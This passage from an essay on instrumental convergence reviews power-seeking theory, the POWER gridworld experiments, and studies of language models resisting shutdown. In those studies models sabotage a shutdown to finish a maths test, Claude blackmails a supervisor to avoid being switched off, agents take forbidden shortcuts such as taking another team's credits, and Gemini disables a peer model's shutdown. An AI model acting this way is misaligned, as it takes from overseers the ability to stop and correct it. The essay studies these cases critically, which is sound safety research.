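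Turner's reason is that reward can train a network without the network representing the reward, let alone wanting more of it. In many methods, the network acts and receives a reward, and then an algorithm adjusts the network so that the actions that led to high reward become more likely. The reward affects the size and direction of the adjustment, and Turner compares it to a learning rate set separately for each piece of data. For example, a sales chatbot that gets a reward for each payment might learn to greet customers warmly and mention discounts. Its reward function would favour hacking a bank to create payments, but the chatbot might never consider this because training never reinforced anything like it.

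This invalidates the step from "most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid shutdown" to "agents trained on most reward functions will avoid shutdown". The theorems remain true, and they still depend on the state representation. Turner was less critical of some of the work. He noted that Turner and Tadepalli had moved away from optimal policies and treated reward more realistically, and he still thought the theorems offered interesting insights into agents that plan with their own utility functions. He criticised Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions but still considered the probability of power-seeking reasonably large.

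More recently, Tarsney points out that results with substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to instrumental convergence in Bostrom's sense, which concerns a wide range of both. Weighting goals by simplicity, restricting them to features and selecting those compatible with training are all assumptions of this kind. A forecast about a particular kind of AI system can be narrower than Bostrom's claim, but it requires evidence about which goals the system's training tends to produce and whether the system plans far enough ahead for power to be useful in pursuing them.

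## What experiments in simulated and realistic environments have found

We need experiments to learn what real systems want and how far ahead they plan. In the earliest experiments, researchers used worlds small enough to calculate POWER in every state. POWER is Turner and colleagues' measure of how well an agent can achieve a range of goals. The agents in these experiments were perfect planners with randomly chosen goals, as in the theorems. In more recent experiments, researchers observe language models, which mostly work on whatever task they are given. A model may resist shutdown to finish that task, but that is weak evidence of what it would do with other goals.

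### One agent in a maze

In 2022, Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER for an agent on a small grid. At each step the agent stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell, and each cell has an independent reward between 0 and 1. On a three-by-three grid, POWER is highest in the centre and lowest in the corners. We can check this by hand for an agent that cares only about the next step. Including its current cell, the agent has five options in the centre, four in the middle of an edge and three in a corner, so its POWER is 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4 respectively.

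In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) next used a maze with 31 cells, first for one agent and then for two. When γ is 0.01, a single agent has the most POWER at junctions and the least at dead ends. When γ is 0.99, POWER is highest in a few cells near the centre of the maze, because the agent now cares about its distance from every place where it might want to settle.

These results confirm that POWER matches the ordinary idea of a good position when a state records only where the agent is. They are weaker evidence of how much position matters, because the agent can undo every move in the maze. As γ approaches 1, its POWER therefore approaches 31/32 in every cell, and the advantage of the centre disappears.

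The map also depends on the state representation. If each state recorded every action so far, including attempts to walk into a wall, the agent would have the same five actions in every cell. The state graph would then be an evenly branching tree, so a dead end would have as much POWER as a junction.

### Two agents with unrelated goals

Harris's next experiments added a second agent, so that one agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI. For each of many goals, the human learns its best policy while the AI moves at random. The human's policy then stays fixed, and the AI learns the best response to it. This order represents an AI that learns far faster than people do. The AI's POWER is the average value it gets from its best policies, and the human's POWER is the average value it gets from its fixed policies once the AI has learned to respond to them.

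On the three-by-three grid, the human and the AI can stand in 81 combinations of positions. If they always have the same goal, they have equal POWER in each combination. The human has slightly more POWER with the AI in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because the AI is better at getting what both of them want. If their goals are independent, positions that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less, with a correlation of about −0.5. Harris mixed the two cases and found that this conflict disappeared only once the correlation between the agents' rewards reached about 0.2.

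The conflict arises even though the agents in this version can pass through each other. This is because each goal gives an independent reward to every combination of positions, so the human's reward depends on where the AI stands. If each goal depended only on the agent's own position, neither agent could affect the other's reward, and the correlation would be exactly zero.

Harris and simonsdsuo repeated the two-agent experiment in the maze with independent goals, and then added a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell. The correlations between the agents' POWER were:

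| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule reduces conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lose options when they stand next to each other, so both do better apart. It increases conflict between far-sighted agents. The AI's POWER is highest when the human is in a dead-end corridor and the AI is close enough to trap it there. This advantage appeared fairly suddenly as Harris and simonsdsuo raised the discount factor, somewhere above 0.9.

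The maze is a small example of what Turner and colleagues conjectured about gaining resources at other agents' expense. Averaged over many goals, the AI gains POWER by taking it from the human, although nobody gave the two agents opposing goals. But a correlation across positions doesn't measure how often the AI goes out of its way to trap the human. Most goals may favour ignoring a gain in POWER that takes extra time, as the teleporter example showed. The human in these experiments also never learns to avoid the corridor.

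Harris later released the code as a toolkit called POWERplay so other researchers could test their own environments. The method requires computing a value for every state under every sampled goal, and even two agents in a 31-cell maze have 961 joint positions.

### A random goal in SafeLife

Earlier, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tried random goals in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. Cells on a large grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent walks around creating and destroying cells, and is rewarded for a task such as filling marked squares with grey cells. The grid also contains fragile green patterns. The reward does not depend on them, so an ordinary agent damages them as it moves around.

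The researchers wanted to prevent this without mentioning green cells. Their method gives the agent a second, auxiliary goal and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could achieve it:

penalty = λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|

Here Q(s, a) is the value, under the auxiliary goal, of taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The formula uses the absolute difference, so it discourages gains in ability as well as losses.

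In smaller worlds, researchers had assigned a random reward to each thing the agent could observe. This would not work in SafeLife, because the agent would have to learn the reward of each screen separately. Turner and colleagues instead collected 100,000 screens from an agent moving at random and trained a neural network to compress each one into a single number, which they used as the auxiliary reward. Nobody chose what the number would represent, but the network computes it from features of the screen, so similar screens tend to get similar rewards.

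Compared with an agent trained by the same algorithm without the penalty, the results were:

| Task | Damage to green patterns | Reward for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% as much | higher |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% as much | lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% as much | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% as much | about the same |

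The researchers were surprised that a single auxiliary goal worked so well. They suspected that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve, so a state good for one goal is usually good for others. This would be false in an evenly branching tree with independent rewards, where how well the agent can do under one goal can't be predicted from how well it can do under another. If they are right, goals built from learned features have the shared structure that unrestricted random goals lack when every action is recorded.

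Other results from the same experiments make this explanation less certain. If the penalty works by protecting what many goals have in common, using more auxiliary goals should help, but penalties based on four or eight goals did worse than one based on a single goal. The researchers also wondered whether the penalty had simply helped the agent learn its main task. They tested each agent in the environments where it had trained. The experiments tested a way to limit an agent's effects, so they don't show that unpenalised agents seek power. Those agents damaged the green patterns because their reward did not discourage it.

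### Language models carry their own action log

A language-model agent usually works from a transcript of its instructions, its earlier messages, the commands it has run and their results. Two different sequences of commands may leave a computer's files identical but still produce different transcripts. Something like an action log, which seemed strange as an unread blog in a model of a student's life, is therefore an ordinary part of these agents' design.

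The transcript stops when somebody shuts the agent down, which makes the tree of possible transcripts uneven. As calculated earlier, most unrestricted goals over such a tree favour at least postponing shutdown. But experimenters give a language model a task in words rather than a random goal over transcripts, and the model also has whatever tendencies its training produced.

A model that resists shutdown might do so under many different goals, or only to finish the particular task it was given. It might also have misunderstood which instruction takes priority, or be imitating the many stories about machines that refuse to be turned off.

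### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In the best-known experiment on this question, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to keep answering problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

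The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent after they explained that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2 per cent when they said the instruction overrode all others.

Google DeepMind researchers ran a similar but stricter test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in only 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. Telling it in advance to allow a shutdown raised this to 84 per cent. In the remaining runs, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to complete its main task, or at least save its progress. Sometimes it speculated that the situation was a trick and that the real puzzle was to finish the test despite the shutdown.

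When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It complied even when they added that the machine would be wiped and given to a newer model. The same instructions produced full compliance from o3 and from o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Palisade's own clarifications had worked less well, both in its own test and in the DeepMind team's version. So whether a model resists depends partly on small differences between instructions that a person might consider equivalent.

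The DeepMind team then returned to the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had finished its task. All three models complied every time. A model that valued survival for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist, but one that valued staying on only as a means to finishing the task would not. The result therefore counts against a general wish to survive and is consistent with an instrumental explanation of the models' behaviour in this one task.

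The DeepMind team attributed the resistance to ambiguous instructions, but several commenters disagreed. One compared the original warning to telling a student to take a quiz but let go of the pen if somebody tries to take it. A student who then hid the pen, the commenter argued, would not be confused about the instruction. Another thought the models had understood the instruction but sometimes gave it less weight than finishing the task. He added that an AI could be dangerous without a lasting wish to survive, because it could work out in each new task that shutdown would prevent success.

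One of the DeepMind researchers replied that it matters where the goal comes from. If the model takes its goal from the prompt, operators can add a rule that shutdown comes first, and the model will probably follow it. A goal built in by training might override such a rule. This difference is important for safety, but both sides agree that the maths test shows models protecting a particular task.

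Thorstad also urges caution because nothing in the test could cause serious harm, it involves only one kind of task, and resistance persisted after clear instructions mainly in one of the thirteen models. The last point is fair as a comment on how hard the behaviour is to prevent, but all three of the most capable models resisted at first, without such instructions.

The model's behaviour in an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, seems harder to explain by an unfinished task. Claude 4 had access to fictional company emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a forum post, notes that models sometimes used blackmail when the threat of replacement was the only pressure, and that explicit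 warnings did not reliably stop them. But the scenario closely resembles a thriller, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may be continuing a familiar plot.

### How far a change of wording moves the results

In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios that test language models for a wider range of behaviour, including evading shutdown, copying themselves and hiding unwanted conduct. A second language model judges whether each response contains instrumental reasoning. The test therefore measures what a model writes in reply to a description, and in most cases the model cannot act.

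Scores on this test depend heavily on what else the prompt contains. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) added one of two short endings to every scenario. The first told the model to prioritise completing its objective and to preserve its ability to act, while the second told it to be transparent and to accept being overridden. For an instruction-following version of Alibaba's Qwen3, 81.7 per cent of responses were judged instrumental with the first ending and 2.8 per cent with the second.

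The version of the same model that had not been trained to follow instructions fell only from 60 to 25 per cent. Much of the difference therefore probably reflects how well a model follows instructions. The first ending is close to an instruction to produce the behaviour that the test counts, so a high score under such a prompt doesn't show that the model would have found the strategy useful on its own.

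Training also changes the scores, though not always in the direction the theory might suggest. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested OLMo-3, an open seven-billion-parameter model, at sixteen points in its training. The final stage was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. If rewarding success makes a model more inclined to seek whatever helps it succeed, the scores should rise during this stage.

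| Point in training | Responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The score rose early and then fell well below its starting point. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, it also fell, from 35.5 per cent at the first stage to 22.4 per cent in the final model. Alparslan and colleagues labelled each scenario by whether its language was openly harmful, whether it served a social good and whether it presented people as an obstacle. Together these features explained about 15 per cent of the variation in scores, too little to account for the fall.

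The exact percentages are unreliable, however. A second model judged the same responses and agreed with the first on 88 per cent of those from the final model, but on only 55 per cent of those from step 200, where the score was highest. Guessing between the two possible labels would produce a similar level of agreement to that at step 200. The fall in the score amounts to ten scenarios out of 76. It is some evidence against the simple prediction that more reinforcement learning leads to more instrumental reasoning, at least when training consists of short problems in which staying switched on or gathering resources is of little use to a model.

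### When the shortcut is useful

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests whether models act for instrumental reasons by changing how useful an action is while keeping the rest of the situation the same. The study placed ten models in seven simulated office jobs, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or finishing an analysis before a machine goes out of service. Each job has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team or interfering with the controls that would end the agent's work. A program checks the files afterwards to see what the agent did, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

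Every model did each job under eight conditions, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. The differences between conditions work out as follows:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with vague rules | 14 |
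| The same, with a task described as critical | 4 |
| The same, with a task described as critical and existential | 3 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, and it is useful | 17 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official procedure is blocked | 37 |

The most informative comparison is between the two conditions that permit the shortcut. The rules were the same, but the number of shortcuts fell from 17 to 1 when the shortcut no longer helped. A model merely imitating a misbehaving machine would have had no obvious reason to stop. Blocking the official procedure had a larger effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37. In most of these runs the models still accepted failure, and they completed the task only 12 per cent of the time.

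Describing the task as critical made no measurable difference, which is mild evidence that models were responding to the practical situation rather than to dramatic language. But the baseline had only four cases, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

The transcripts support the same conclusion. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined all 86 cases and found that 83 involved a shortcut meant to complete the task. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official procedure first. In one budget job, the model GLM-5.1 took the missing credits from another team and explained that the finance department could sort it out later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the job unfinished. Only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts contained clear signs that the model suspected a test, though a model could suspect one without writing it down.

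Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced none. All ten models faced the same incentives, so a shortcut's usefulness alone doesn't determine whether a model takes it. Training can evidently produce systems that recognise a useful shortcut and leave it alone. Instructions also matter. In a follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked, and in 4 of 18 after the researchers added a reminder of the rules. Offering an approved way to report the problem reduced the number just as much.

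The study gives better evidence than the maths test that models sometimes break rules because doing so helps with a task. It covers several kinds of jobs and separates whether a shortcut is useful from whether it is allowed. But each job has its own workspace and its own shortcut, and three of the seven jobs account for 73 of the 86 cases. The authors accept that such evidence doesn't establish convergence across final goals.

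### Protecting other models

Some behaviour doesn't fit the instrumental account so easily. Dawn Song and her colleagues tested whether models would protect other models from shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reported that in 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had worked well with. Song said the prompts did not stress the importance of completing any goal.

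That detail matters because a Google DeepMind study found that models hardly ever sabotaged anything to preserve themselves unless their prompts contained such language. Song's result can't be explained that way. But it is unclear what the model gained by protecting its peer. If the peer was no use for the task, instrumental convergence doesn't explain why the model protected it. Loyalty copied from human writing would explain the behaviour at least as well. A version of the experiment in which the peer is useful in only some trials would help to decide between these explanations.

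### Varying the goal and keeping the environment fixed

A direct test of instrumental convergence would use one workspace, one approaching shutdown and many different tasks. Staying on would help with some of the tasks. With others, the model would already have finished, or the task itself would require the machine to be off, as when a user wants to free its memory for another program. Researchers would also vary the wording and the setting while leaving each task the same. The main explanations then make different predictions:

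| Explanation for resisting shutdown | When the task changes | When only the wording or setting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on is a means to many goals | Resists in most tasks that shutdown would interrupt, but not in the others | Little change |
| Staying on is a final goal | Resists even when the task is finished or requires shutdown | Little change |
| The instructions are unclear | Resists where it misjudges what the user wants | Stops once it understands |
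| The model is imitating fiction | Resists even where staying on is useless | Resists more when the setting resembles a story |

The DeepMind team's test with a shutdown after the final answer includes one part of this design, and *Instrumental Choices* includes another, making the shortcut useless. Neither tests a wide range of goals in the same environment.

A model might resist shutdown because it misunderstood ambiguous instructions. Telling it that shutdown comes first doesn't isolate this explanation, because it both clarifies the instructions and changes what the user has asked for, and either change could reduce resistance. Researchers could instead show the original instructions to another copy of the model and ask what the user wants. If that copy correctly answers that the user wants the shutdown to go ahead, but the first copy resists, misunderstanding is a poor explanation.

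One commenter on the DeepMind analysis suggested giving models their goals through further training instead of the prompt. This would show whether models still resist shutdown when no other instruction competes with the shutdown request. It would also more closely resemble the systems that Carlsmith and others worry about, which acquire unwanted goals during training.

The same set-up could test Ofer's assumption about the action log. In some runs, a model that accepts shutdown would lose all further influence, while in others it could keep writing to a file that nobody reads. If models had unrestricted goals over everything they write, the file would make shutdown far more attractive, as the complete log did in the switch-off example. If their goals concern the task and ignore such records, the file should make no difference.
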